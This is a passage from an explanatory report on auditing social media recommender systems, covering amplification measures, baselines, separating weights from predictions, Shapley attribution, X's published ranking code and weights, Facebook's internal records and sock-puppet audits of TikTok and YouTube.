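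The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose 100 users get each feed. In the baseline, 60 see two diet videos each, or 120 in total. In the ranked feed, 30 see ten each, or 300 in total. Reach amplification is 30/60 − 1 = −50%, while impression amplification is 300/120 − 1 = +150%. *Auditing the audits* found a similar pattern in posts by French members of parliament. Among far-left users, 9.7% fewer saw anything from the far-left party LFI in the ranked feed, but LFI's posts appeared there 34.4% more often.

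The right measure depends on the harm. Reach is better if a single video can do the damage, as with instructions for a dangerous stunt. Impressions are better for the rabbit holes in the Commission's TikTok case, because those consist of repetition. But an average over all users can hide a few very bad feeds, so the auditor might instead report the share of teenagers for whom stunt clips exceed, say, 20 of every 100 videos.

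The choice of T can also change the result. Huszár and colleagues found that in Canada the ranked feed amplified the Conservatives' posts by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%, but when they measured each politician separately, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 people in the baseline and 200 in the ranked feed, so each has an amplification of 100%. If their audiences are separate in the baseline but identical in the ranked feed, the pair reaches 200 people in both, and their joint amplification is zero.

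The choice of U can do the same. *Auditing the audits* concluded that the ranking mostly favoured whatever matched each user's own politics. Far-left users, for example, saw 42.2% more posts from Communist members of parliament and 30.8% fewer from the centrist party LREM. Across all users, however, posts by far-right members appeared 69.6% more often in the ranked feed. These figures come from a simplified model of Twitter, but they show how an overall average can make a response to user demand look like a political preference in the recommender.

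### Choosing a baseline

*Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical lecture on the distribution of attention, points out that "amplification" presupposes a baseline, and that it is unclear what this should be. Auditors often use a reverse-chronological feed. Ordering by time is also a ranking rule, and it favours accounts that post often, although the feed is familiar and many people think of it as what they would see without an algorithm.

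Suppose a teenager follows ten accounts. One posts 36 stunt clips a day and the other nine post four harmless videos each, so stunt clips make up half of a day's chronological feed. If the ranked feed contains 25% stunt clips, their impression amplification relative to the chronological feed is −50%, and the platform can report that its recommender protects children. A baseline that gave each account equal space would contain 10% stunt clips, and the same ranked feed would then have an amplification of +150%.

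A chronological feed, by definition, gives more visibility to accounts that post more. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models such a feed by making each followed account's visibility strictly proportional to how much it posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an audit of Twitter, likewise notes that accounts can gain visibility by flooding the chronological timeline with posts, but not the engagement-based one. *Auditing the audits* still used the chronological baseline, to stay comparable with earlier audits and because there was no accepted alternative.

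No baseline is neutral, but each answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts from followed accounts | The effect of ranking, and of adding posts from strangers | Favours frequent posters |
| Randomly chosen posts | The effect of all selection, relative to supply | People use such a feed less |
| The platform's feed without profiling | The effect of personalisation | The platform chooses how to rank it |
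| The same recommender with one part changed | The effect of that part | Needs the platform's help or a rebuilt copy |

A ranked feed can affect even a randomised baseline that is meant to exclude it. In the Twitter experiment, people with the chronological feed still saw posts that users of the ranked feed had shared. Huszár and colleagues thought this probably made their estimates too low. Twitter had also used the comparison to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed changed partly because of the experiment.

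The 2026 audit of X compared the For You and Following feeds within each account, which removes differences between people. The auditors also fixed each account's politics and behaviour in advance, which keeps the comparison groups stable. But X can still learn from both feeds, so what an account does in one may affect what X shows it in the other.

The first three baselines in the table can show that the ranking or the personalisation adds to a harm, but they treat the recommender as a single unit. Huszár and colleagues measured amplification in seven countries but left its mechanism to further research. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) points out that methods that look only at outputs can show how a system behaves but not why.

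### Why the feed alone cannot reveal the cause

When a recommender ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions, S = Σₖ wₖ pₖ, the order depends on each weight and its prediction only through their product. Doubling a weight and halving its prediction therefore changes nothing that a user or an outside auditor could see.

Suppose post A is an insult that provokes replies and post B is a holiday photo that people like. X has published the weights in the first two rows, and the probabilities are invented.

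| Case | Reply weight | Reply probability used for A and B | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, high weight | 13.5 | 0.02 and 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.2175 | A |
| Accurate model, low weight | 5.0 | 0.02 and 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.175 | B |
| Model overstates replies 2.7 times, low weight | 5.0 | 0.054 and 0.0135 | 0.32 | 0.2175 | A |

In every row the like weight is 0.5, and the like probabilities are 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B. In the first case, A scores 13.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.32. Cutting the reply weight to 5.0 puts B, the photo, first. But if the model then overstates every reply probability by a factor of 2.7, every post's score returns to its old value, because 5.0 × 2.7 = 13.5.

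The first and third cases therefore produce identical feeds from different faults. In the first, the insult ranks first because of the value the platform placed on replies, and better predictions would not change its rank. In the third, it ranks first because the model's predictions are wrong, perhaps because it learned from logs in which argumentative users were overrepresented. An auditor with access to the platform's records could tell the two apart by checking predictions against results. If the model predicts a 5.4% chance of a reply each of the 1,000 times a post is shown, and only about 20 replies arrive, it is overestimating the chance of a reply.

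The weights are much easier to recover once the predictions are known. Li and Gao prove that a complete ordering of every possible combination of predictions determines the weights up to a common multiplier. A real feed contains far fewer combinations, so it gives only a range of possible weights. For example, with accurate predictions and a like weight of 0.5, A ranks above B whenever the reply weight exceeds about 6.7, so seeing A first doesn't show whether that weight is 7 or 70. Some changes to the weights also barely affect the order. When Li and Gao put X's August 2026 weights into their simulation, the new order had a correlation of 0.995 with the old one.

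The same difficulty arises beyond weighted sums. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how to infer what people want from what they do, dividing behaviour into a reward, which is what someone pursues, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. They proved that any reward fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that perfectly maximises a reward produces the same behaviour as one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward, and the two explanations are about equally simple.

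Observing the behaviour in more situations doesn't necessarily help either. An auditor of a feed could add thousands of automated accounts and measure a harm more precisely without learning whether it came from the weights or the predictions. But the theorem applies to observers who see only behaviour and assume nothing about how it arises. An auditor who can inspect a recommender or change its parts has more evidence.

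An auditor who has the correct weights can still be misled by treating them as a statement of the platform's values. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online explainer, quotes Twitter's documentation as saying that engineers originally chose weights so that each action contributed about equally to the score. Replies are rare, so they needed a high weight to count as much as likes. Engineers may also use weights to compensate for errors in the model. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) shows that a weighted sum of predictions can be systematically off even when each prediction is right on average, and that different weights may then predict the intended total better.

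### Three contrasts that separate the causes

To tell the causes apart, an auditor changes one part of the system, keeps the others fixed and measures the same outcome again. Each of the following contrasts changes a different part.

| Contrast | What changes | What stays fixed | What a large difference points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The scoring rule, weights or prediction targets | The model and the data | The objective |
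| Data | The logs that the model learns from | The objective and the training method | Logged-data bias |
| Retraining | The random starting values and the order of the training examples | The objective and the data | Chance in training |

Comparing objectives is simplest when only the scoring rule or its weights change, because the same trained model can be used throughout. Li and Gao did this in their simulation of X. A new prediction target, such as satisfaction instead of watch time, requires training a new model. The auditor should then keep the logs, model design and training procedure the same, and train several copies for each target to distinguish the target's effect from random variation between training runs.

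To test whether the data caused the harm, the auditor retrains the model on corrected logs, or on reactions to randomly chosen videos, and keeps the original objective. The old and new datasets should be about the same size. Otherwise the new model may behave differently just because it had less data.

Retraining the model with everything else fixed can show that a harm was an accident of one training run, for instance if stunt clips make up 12% of children's feeds under the deployed model but about 6% under each of nine retrained copies. It also shows how large a difference has to be to exceed the normal variation between runs. If identical training runs vary between 11% and 13%, a drop from 12% to 11.5% after a repair doesn't show that the repair worked.

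Feedback loops are part of training dynamics, but an auditor cannot detect one by retraining a model once on fixed logs. The auditor has to let each version of the model produce the logs for the next while keeping the objective the same. Feedback also affects live tests of a new objective. At first the objective's new weights act on an unchanged model, but after a few weeks the model has learned from the behaviour those weights encouraged. The auditor should therefore specify in advance whether to measure the immediate effect or the effect after several rounds of retraining.

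A single contrast is rarely enough to tell the causes apart. In the example of the insult and the photo, a sufficiently low reply weight puts the photo first even when the fault is an overstated prediction. A drop in harm after a change of weights therefore doesn't prove that the weights were at fault. The auditor also has to correct the predictions and see whether the harm persists. In the example, with accurate predictions, the insult still ranks first at a reply weight of 13.5, but the photo ranks first at 5.0.

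The result of each comparison also depends on what the auditor substitutes for the part being tested. Replacing a watch-time target with a random order would remove nearly all the effects of ranking, so almost any objective would appear harmful. A smaller change, such as capping how much watch time counts toward the target, might make the same objective appear harmless. The fairest replacement is probably one the platform could realistically adopt, since a regulator could then demand it.

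### Dividing the harm between two faults

When a recommender has more than one fault, people will want to know how much of the harm each one causes. Suppose an auditor of the imaginary video app has run all four combinations of the deployed and repaired parts, with several training runs for each. The shares of stunt clips in the children's feeds are:

| | Original data | Repaired data |
|---|---|---|
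| Original objective | 12% | 9% |
| Repaired objective | 7% | 6% |

Repairing both parts lowers the share by six percentage points, from 12% to 6%. If the auditor repairs the objective first, the share falls to 7%, and repairing the data then lowers it to 6%, so the auditor attributes five points to the objective and one to the data. If the auditor repairs the data first, the share falls to 9% and then to 6%, so the auditor attributes three points to each.

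Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the faults overlap. The two repairs remove five and three points when made separately, or eight in total, but only six when made together. Either repair alone would remove the same two points' worth of stunt clips, perhaps because those clips reach the feed only when a watch-time target acts on lopsided logs. Those two points count toward whichever repair is made first.

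Banks have the same problem when they explain why a forecast of loan losses has changed. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, Mei and Lin (2026) describe the usual practice of replacing one input at a time and rerunning the forecast after each replacement. The steps always add up to the total change, but each input's share depends on the order of replacement. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) warn that such an attribution is "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

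Their solution is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing a joint payoff among players. It gives each part its average contribution over all possible orders. Here the objective gets (5 + 3)/2 = 4 points and the data get (1 + 3)/2 = 2, which amounts to splitting the two overlapping points equally. For k parts, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

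The sum runs over every group S of parts that does not include part i. Here v(S) is how much harm falls after repairing the parts in S, and the fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the parts in which exactly those in S come before i.

Budhathoki and colleagues list four properties that only this rule satisfies together. The shares add up to the total, parts that always contribute equally get equal shares, a part that never affects the outcome gets no share, and the shares from two separate outcomes can be added. A share can be negative, which might happen if cleaner logs made the model better at finding clips that a bad objective rewards.

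#### How the method can favour one side

A party that knows the four results can choose the order of repairs that suits it. A company that wants to defend its objective would repair the data first and report that the objective caused half of the improvement. Its critics would repair the objective first and report five-sixths. The Shapley value gives two-thirds.

A fixed order is legitimate if there is a good reason for it. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method that changes earlier causes before later ones and needs far fewer calculations than Shapley averaging. In a recommender, neither the data nor the weights clearly come first. The data come before the model's predictions and the weights come after them, which would seem to be a reason to repair the data first, but yesterday's objective influenced what people saw, and so what entered today's logs.

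Averaging over orders leaves other choices open, including how to divide the system into parts. Suppose repairing both the objective and the data reduces the harm by six points, but repairing either alone does nothing. Each then gets three points. If the company counts two kinds of data fault as separate parts, and all three repairs are necessary, each part gets two. The objective's share drops from a half to a third although the recommender has not changed. Mei and Lin recommend choosing the groups before seeing any results. They also describe a version of the method that divides the total first between groups and then within them, which would keep the objective's share at three points.

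Some combinations may be impossible to run. For example, a repaired objective that predicts satisfaction can't be trained on the original logs if they contain no satisfaction surveys. When inputs depend on each other, Mei and Lin advise merging them into one part or arranging them in a hierarchy that the analyst can justify. For a recommender, merging would mean reporting a joint effect for the objective and the data, and stating that the audit can't divide it between them. The number of combinations is also a limit, because k parts have 2ᵏ of them. Two parts need four versions of the recommender and five need 32, not counting repeated training runs.

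Shapley values are useful for apportioning responsibility, but they do not predict the effect of a remedy. If the Commission ordered the imaginary company to repair only its objective, stunt clips would fall by five points, not by the four points of the objective's Shapley value. If the company had already repaired its data, repairing the objective would reduce them by three. An auditor should therefore publish all four results along with any average, so that a regulator can look up the effect of the order it is considering.

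#### What remains after both repairs

The 6% that remains is not necessarily acceptable, and the table does not show what causes it. Some of it may reflect user demand or the supply of stunt clips. Some may come from parts of the recommender that the auditor did not change, such as the shortlist, or from a feedback loop that takes several rounds of retraining to fade. The repairs may also be incomplete.

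Part of the remaining 6% may be classifier error. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless videos adds nearly three points to every figure in the table, which would be almost half of that 6%. The error hardly affects the differences between the figures, because it raises them all by about the same amount. The estimated effects of the repairs are therefore more reliable than the estimate of the remaining harm, provided that the classifier makes similar mistakes on all four feeds. The auditor can check this by having people label a random sample of videos from each feed.

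## Reading the code, the settings and the company's records

To test whether the objective causes a harm, an auditor first has to find the coded objective, and companies often store its parts in different places. Engineers write the scoring rule and the prediction targets into the program, while the weights are usually in settings that staff can change without editing the program. Staff record the reasons for these choices in memos and test reports.

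Outsiders rarely read a platform's code, settings or internal records. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code, and that one concerned news apps. Their audit, published in November 2026, covers recommender code that X released voluntarily. The same method would work on any platform whose code a regulator or researcher can obtain.

### Tracing the feed back to its sources

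The version of X's code that Bekavac and Mayer studied has about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services. Even a complete reading would miss much of what shapes the feed, because X left most weights, thresholds and experiment settings out of the release. They therefore started from the finished timeline and worked backwards in five steps:

1. List the components worth inspecting, using the company's help pages and its staff's posts. For X, these included the badges it sells to subscribers and the uses of Grok, its language model.
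2. Open the code at the point where it assembles the timeline, and follow the connections from there to each component on the list.
3. Check that the live product can reach the component, and set aside any code that it can't reach.
4. Trace every signal the component uses back to its origin, which may be inside the release or in an outside service, an unreleased module or a setting.
5. Grade each component by how much of it is visible, and record a dead end wherever running code depends on something missing from the release.

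The researchers used the company's statements only to decide where to look, and based every finding on the code itself. They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references, then checked each claim by hand. Some readers of X's code are less careful. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, the most widely shared summary of a later release came from an account called Grok Bot and was labeled "Made with AI".

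The reachability check in step 3 can change an audit's conclusions. X's 2025 update rebuilt the For You feed around a single pipeline but left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. These old files read 36 parameters that the 2025 release doesn't define, including 17 scoring weights and some filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who skipped the check might accuse X of hiding those weights or suppressing its competitors, although the released For You feed no longer uses the weights or the filters.

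X's 2025 code release no longer applies the multipliers that raised paying subscribers' scores in 2023, but the ranking model still takes an author's blue badge as an input. If the badge still raises subscribers' posts in the ranking, the model may have learned to predict more engagement for them, and there is no longer a multiplier to delete. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X for the scores of matched posts with the badge signal switched on and off.

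### How much of each component is visible

Step 5 sorts the components into four classes of inspectability.

| Class | What the release contains | Example from X | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation to between 0 and 100 | What the component does and how strongly |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow (0.75 by default) | What it does, but not how strongly |
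| III, interface only | A call to an outside service or private model | The component that attaches Grok's labels to posts | Which signals come back, but not how the service produces them |
| IV, opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds | That it exists |

Bekavac and Mayer followed a sample post through X's system. The post is a reply by a subscriber with a blue badge, and X might show it to someone who doesn't follow the subscriber. A service called tweet-mixer finds the reply by merging about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Settings determine which sources run (Class II), and several sources query outside indexes (Class III). The reply must be less than 48 hours old and new to the viewer, and the code for both rules is complete (Class I). Outside services then supply the author's badge status, a score for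 how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels (Class III).

Next, a model called Navi, which X did not release, predicts 15 kinds of engagement (Class III). The code adds up the predictions using weights that X sets elsewhere (Class II). It multiplies the total by 0.75 because the author is a stranger and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of the original score. X may use other factors in practice. Four optional filters can then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The code mixes the remaining posts with about twenty other modules. Advertisements and some other modules go in fixed positions (Class I), but a video carousel depends on a product whose code is missing altogether (Class IV).

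An auditor can therefore describe every stage the reply goes through without knowing whether it would appear at the top of the feed or not at all.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends across the whole release. Three are missing settings, six are models, services or data behind a visible interface, and four are little more than names. The most serious for an audit of the objective is the set of 30 scoring weights, which all default to 0.0. X must use other values, because with these every post would score zero. The permitted ranges show that the weight on a report can't be positive and that the five weights on viewing time can't be negative. But 22 weights can be anything from −10,000 to 10,000, so their ranges don't show whether X rewards the action or penalises it.

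The release also contains an option, off by default, to vary the weights randomly for each user and day. If X has used it and the weights varied independently of each other, an auditor could use X's logs to estimate how each weight affects the feed.

### X's releases and the August 2026 weights

Studies of X's "algorithm" often describe different systems, because X has released its code several times. X, then called Twitter, published the first version on 31 March 2023. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing described it as highly redacted and incomplete. It came with a list of weights in a companion repository, and the Knight First Amendment Institute noted soon afterwards that Twitter had already updated the list once. Li and Gao rebuilt this first version.

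X made a substantial update to the repository in July 2023 and did not make another until September 2025. Amnesty International's *X's Recommender System and the 2024 Racist Riots* (2025) appeared a month before the second update, so the newest code it could draw on was a year old when the riots took place in Britain. The second update added 65,319 lines, including the connections to Grok, and Bekavac and Mayer audited this version.

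In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a separate repository, under the name of xAI, the company that develops Grok. helloai's *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model* observes that the new system is mostly a single large neural network, whereas the 2023 system had hundreds of hand-built features. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the release did little to explain how X works. An update on 15 May added, among other things, the code that places advertisements, according to the notes in xAI's *x-algorithm*.

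X published the weights in this repository on 13 August 2026. Along with them, it released filtering code, systems for scoring spam and abuse, and the code that trains and runs its new ranking model, Phoenix (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). The codebase grew to 10 to 15 times its previous size, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

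The August release largely closes the most serious gap for feeds served since then, because an auditor can read which actions X rewards. For example, a copied link has a weight of 20, which is 40 times that of a like, while a block has a weight of −31.2 and a report −234. But these weights can't replace the 30 zeros in the 2025 release, because those zeros belong to an older system built around Navi. The August file has weights for about sixty predictions by Phoenix, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code. Someone investigating a harm from 2025 would still have to ask X for the weights it used at the time.

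The weights also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the releases, the X user Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period. Only the relative size of the weights affects the order of posts, so the penalty for "not interested" fell from 86.4 likes to 78.7, even though its own weight grew. An auditor therefore has to match each measurement of the feed to the full set of weights in force that day. Even that may not be enough, because some of X's settings also depend on which experiment group a user is in.

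#### How to read a weight

The weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to the likes or reports a post has already received. Reports have such a large weight because they are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes. Soon after the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and mistakenly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. X added a clarification to the code the next day.

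The following invented post shows how misleading the bare weights can be:

| Prediction for one viewer | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a like | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| 1% chance of a reply | 5 | 0.050 |
| 0.005% chance of a report | −234 | −0.012 |
| 10 seconds of viewing | 0.004 per second | 0.040 |

Viewing time has the smallest weight in the table but contributes more than the like, because it enters the formula in seconds rather than as a probability. This assumes that X doesn't rescale the model's estimate first. If it does, the contribution could be much smaller or larger. An auditor looking for a watch-time objective needs to check the units before deciding that a weight of 0.004 is negligible.

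The reply weight isn't always 5 either. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a bonus that raises it to 20 for original posts when the viewer and the author follow each other. With the bonus, the reply in the table would contribute 0.2, more than everything else combined. The objective includes this bonus and the adjustments X makes to scores after the sum, such as reducing the second post by the same author to 62.5% of its score.

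### What the code cannot show

The scoring rule combines predictions, so reading it can't reveal a harmful pattern in them. For example, if Phoenix had learned from skewed logs that teenagers with new accounts want extreme-diet posts, the published code would be the same as if it hadn't. X supplies synthetic data and small configurations, and Keith Coleman, its head of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. This lets them check how the program works, but a model trained on synthetic data can't reproduce a pattern learned from X's users. To find such a pattern, an auditor needs the trained model, or at least a way to send it test posts and see its predictions.

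Code is also less informative when a language model classifies the posts. Bekavac and Mayer found no definition in the 2025 release of what makes a post "slop", "spam" or "low quality". Grok makes that judgement and the code receives only the result. If Grok labels harmless posts about depression as low quality, an auditor can't tell from the label alone whether the instructions define the category badly, which is a fault in the design, or Grok is misapplying a sensible definition. Publishing the instructions would help, but Grok may label the same post differently on a second run, so an auditor also needs the original labels, which X stores.

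The labels can change the objective. According to Mick, X now uses Grok to mark posts that fish for replies, and X says predicted replies "are not counted" when it ranks those posts. This rule would make the reply weight effectively zero for a marked post, whatever the settings file contains. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live, because one of the switches that control it is missing from the public code.

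Such uncertainty is common, because a feature can exist in the code without affecting anyone's feed. The 2025 release contains a Grok label for a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no contrary evidence in the release. But the system can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it served to each viewer, and nobody outside X can tell what its unreleased services do with those counts. X has started letting some users download totals of the visibility labels on their own accounts and posts, which may eventually give outsiders some evidence of how X applies those labels.

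Finally, X may not be running the code it publishes. Messing saw no sign in 2023 that the released code was inauthentic, but authentic code can still be old or incomplete. X's notes to the older repository mention passing outsiders' suggestions to its "internal repository", so the public copy is separate from the one its engineers use. *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026) reports that Musk promised in July to let third parties verify that the running system matches the public code. X's August statement, as quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), announced the code and the label tool but did not mention this verification.

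A regulator could check whether X runs the published scoring code with the same settings by replaying a few thousand past requests. It would run the predictions and labels that X recorded for those requests through the code and compare the resulting order with the feed that X served. Phoenix scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so the regulator could recover one post's score without reconstructing the whole batch. Large mismatches would suggest that X was running different code or different settings. A close match would confirm the scoring stage, but not the earlier stages that choose the candidates.

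### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

Code shows what a company built, but internal records can show why the company built it and what happened when it made changes. The best-known records of this kind are Facebook's. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations among friends and family. Documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, revealed details in 2021 of how the company measured these interactions. Haugen later worked with Edelson and McCoy to compare five platforms' feeds.

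Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the measure in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Further multipliers depended on the relationship between the people involved. The measure had a proxy gap, in the sense used for the imaginary video app. The stated objective was meaningful interaction, but the points rewarded any interaction that took some effort, including the many long comments a furious argument produces.

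Facebook's researchers saw the consequences of the new ranking and warned in an internal memo that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The ranking also changed what was posted. A political party in Poland told Facebook that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of it. An audit that treated the supply of posts as fixed would have missed this effect of the objective.

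Memos like these show that staff suspected the objective, which is weaker evidence than a test, but Facebook also ran tests. Its ranking system boosted posts that it predicted people would reshare in long chains. When the company tried reducing that boost for civic and health posts, less false content spread, and it adopted the change for those topics in 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change more widely if that meant a material loss of interactions. The memo matters to a regulator because it shows that the company knew of a remedy and what it thought it would lose by extending it.

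Another test changed a single weight. *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that Facebook began counting an angry-face reaction as five likes in 2017. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

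This comes close to isolating the effect of the objective, since Facebook changed a weight and then measured the harm. It is good evidence that the weight contributed. To estimate how much, a regulator would need to know how the test was designed, how large the effects were, and what else the company changed at the time.

Facebook replied that political divisions in many countries had been growing long before social media existed, and that its ranking change was not their source. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team working to limit this. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of deliberate mischaracterisations. The documents support the finding that certain weights put more toxic and false posts in people's feeds, which is what an audit of a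 recommender has to establish. Facebook's point about political divisions is reasonable, but it addresses the broader claim that a scoring weight divided whole societies, which the documents don't show.

Leaked documents also have limits. Haugen could copy only documents she had access to, and one team's memo may leave out another team's objections. A regulator with the power to demand records can ask for the complete set. The most useful records for finding the cause of harm are probably the dated history of every weight and the test results for every change, including changes the company rejected.

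### The access each kind of reading needs

| What the auditor reads | Access needed | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | None | The form of the scoring rule and which mechanisms exist |
| Settings | Publication, or a request for the values in force on given dates and in each experiment group | The weights at the time of the harm |
| Trained model, a language model's instructions and stored labels | Supervised use of the model, and the platform's logs | What the model learned, and how posts got their labels |
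| Weight history, test results and memos | A regulator's order, an approved research request, a lawsuit or a leak | Why the company chose its objective, and what happened when it changed it |

The DSA's provision for vetted researchers doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that nothing in it rules out a request for code. Their list of dead ends in tracing the feed also helps researchers answer companies' complaint that they make vague, speculative requests. A researcher who has traced the feed back to a missing setting can ask X for, say, the production values of the 30 ranking weights between 1 and 28 March 2025. That request would be hard to call vague, though X could still claim trade secrecy.

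## Testing the feed with automated accounts

X is unusual in publishing its ranking code. On other platforms, an outsider can still study the recommender by opening automated accounts, giving them habits and recording what the feed shows them. Auditors call these accounts sock puppets.

A sock-puppet audit is an experiment. If two groups of accounts differ in only one respect, and their feeds differ by more than chance, the recommender must be responding to that respect. An audit reveals more about the cause of a harm when less differs between the groups. For instance, accounts with different interests draw on different supplies of videos, whereas accounts that differ only in one action draw on the same supply.

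### From new account to comparison

Suppose an auditor suspects that a video app recommends a large number of stunt clips to teenagers once they have watched a few. The audit has six steps, and the choices at each step affect the result.

1. Create the accounts. The auditor chooses how many to open, their ages and locations, and whether to use the website or the phone app. Earlier TikTok audits mostly used the website, although about two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, according to Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*.
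2. Train one group on the interest. Its accounts might search for stunts and watch the first 25 results, watch several stunt channels, or also follow creators and like their videos. Heavier training makes an effect easier to detect but represents fewer real teenagers.
3. Keep everything else the same. The comparison accounts should run at the same hours, on the same kind of device and from the same place, because a clip that goes viral on a Tuesday will turn up in many feeds regardless of training.
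4. Record the feed. The accounts have to do something while they scroll, and whatever they do is a further signal. Accounts that skip everything gradually lose their trained interest, and accounts that watch every stunt clip strengthen it.
5. Label the videos. People can label a few hundred by hand. For tens of thousands, recent audits use language models and check a sample against human labels.
6. Compare the groups on a measure fixed in advance, such as stunt clips per 100 videos.

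The comparison should treat each account, not each video, as one observation. If five accounts in each group record 1,000 videos each, the auditor has 10,000 videos but only ten independent histories, because a clip that an account watches early on affects what it gets afterwards. One or two accounts that were shown a stunt clip in their first minute by chance could produce most of the difference between the groups. Opening more accounts reduces this problem, while scrolling for longer does little. *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok* (Ge, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) used about 200 accounts during the 2024 US election.

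### Accounts with different interests

The best-known large audit of this kind is a 2023 study of YouTube by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues. They gave 100,000 accounts the viewing histories of people with different political leanings, then followed the recommendations from one video to the next. The recommendations tended to match each account's leaning, and for right-leaning accounts the match grew closer as the trail continued. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. Channels that the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, though more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one.

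With 100,000 accounts, such patterns are unlikely to be due to chance, but the other explanations remain. YouTube may have hosted more videos for right-leaning viewers to move on to, its model may have predicted longer viewing by those viewers, or its objective may have rewarded that viewing too much.

*Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026, EPJ Data Science) measured how quickly TikTok's For You feed adapts, using bots that engaged with videos according to different assigned interests. Videos that matched a bot's interest became much more common, typically within the first 200 videos it watched. The strength of the effect varied between interests. As a feed filled with videos matching the assigned interest, the range of hashtags shrank sharply.

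Two hundred views by one new account can hardly change what a model with more than a billion users has learned. The feed probably changes this quickly because the account's history is one of the model's inputs, though continuous updates to the model could make this hard to distinguish from new learning. If the history explains the change, a harm that appears this fast comes from something already in the system when the account opened, which could still be a target that rewards repetition or a prediction that the model learned from skewed logs.

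*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) compared topics directly. Of its 68 accounts, 64 took one side on a flat earth, vaccination, climate change or US politics, and also engaged with cooking videos as a neutral comparison. The other four engaged with both sides of US politics. After a day of training, each account spent 9 or 15 days on the For You page. The language model GPT-4.1 used each video's description and transcript to judge whether the video matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest. On hand-labelled test videos, the model identified the four polarising topics with 95% to 98% accuracy and the side taken with 90% to 100%.

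The feeds adapted more strongly to cooking than to the polarising topics, except for US politics. On vaccination and climate change, they drifted towards neutral videos. The feeds mostly reinforced the side an account had taken, but on US politics they drifted towards videos opposing the right.

TikTok could be showing few videos about vaccines and climate change because it has few to show, rather than because it deliberately holds them back. In the tests by Kaplan and colleagues, an untrained account that skipped everything got 17 cooking videos out of 200, but only three each about fitness and sports betting. A recommender that responded equally to every interest might therefore still serve more cooking videos, because it had more to choose from. To separate supply from ranking, an auditor would also need to estimate, perhaps from public data, how many suitable videos TikTok held on each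 topic.

### The TikTok election audit

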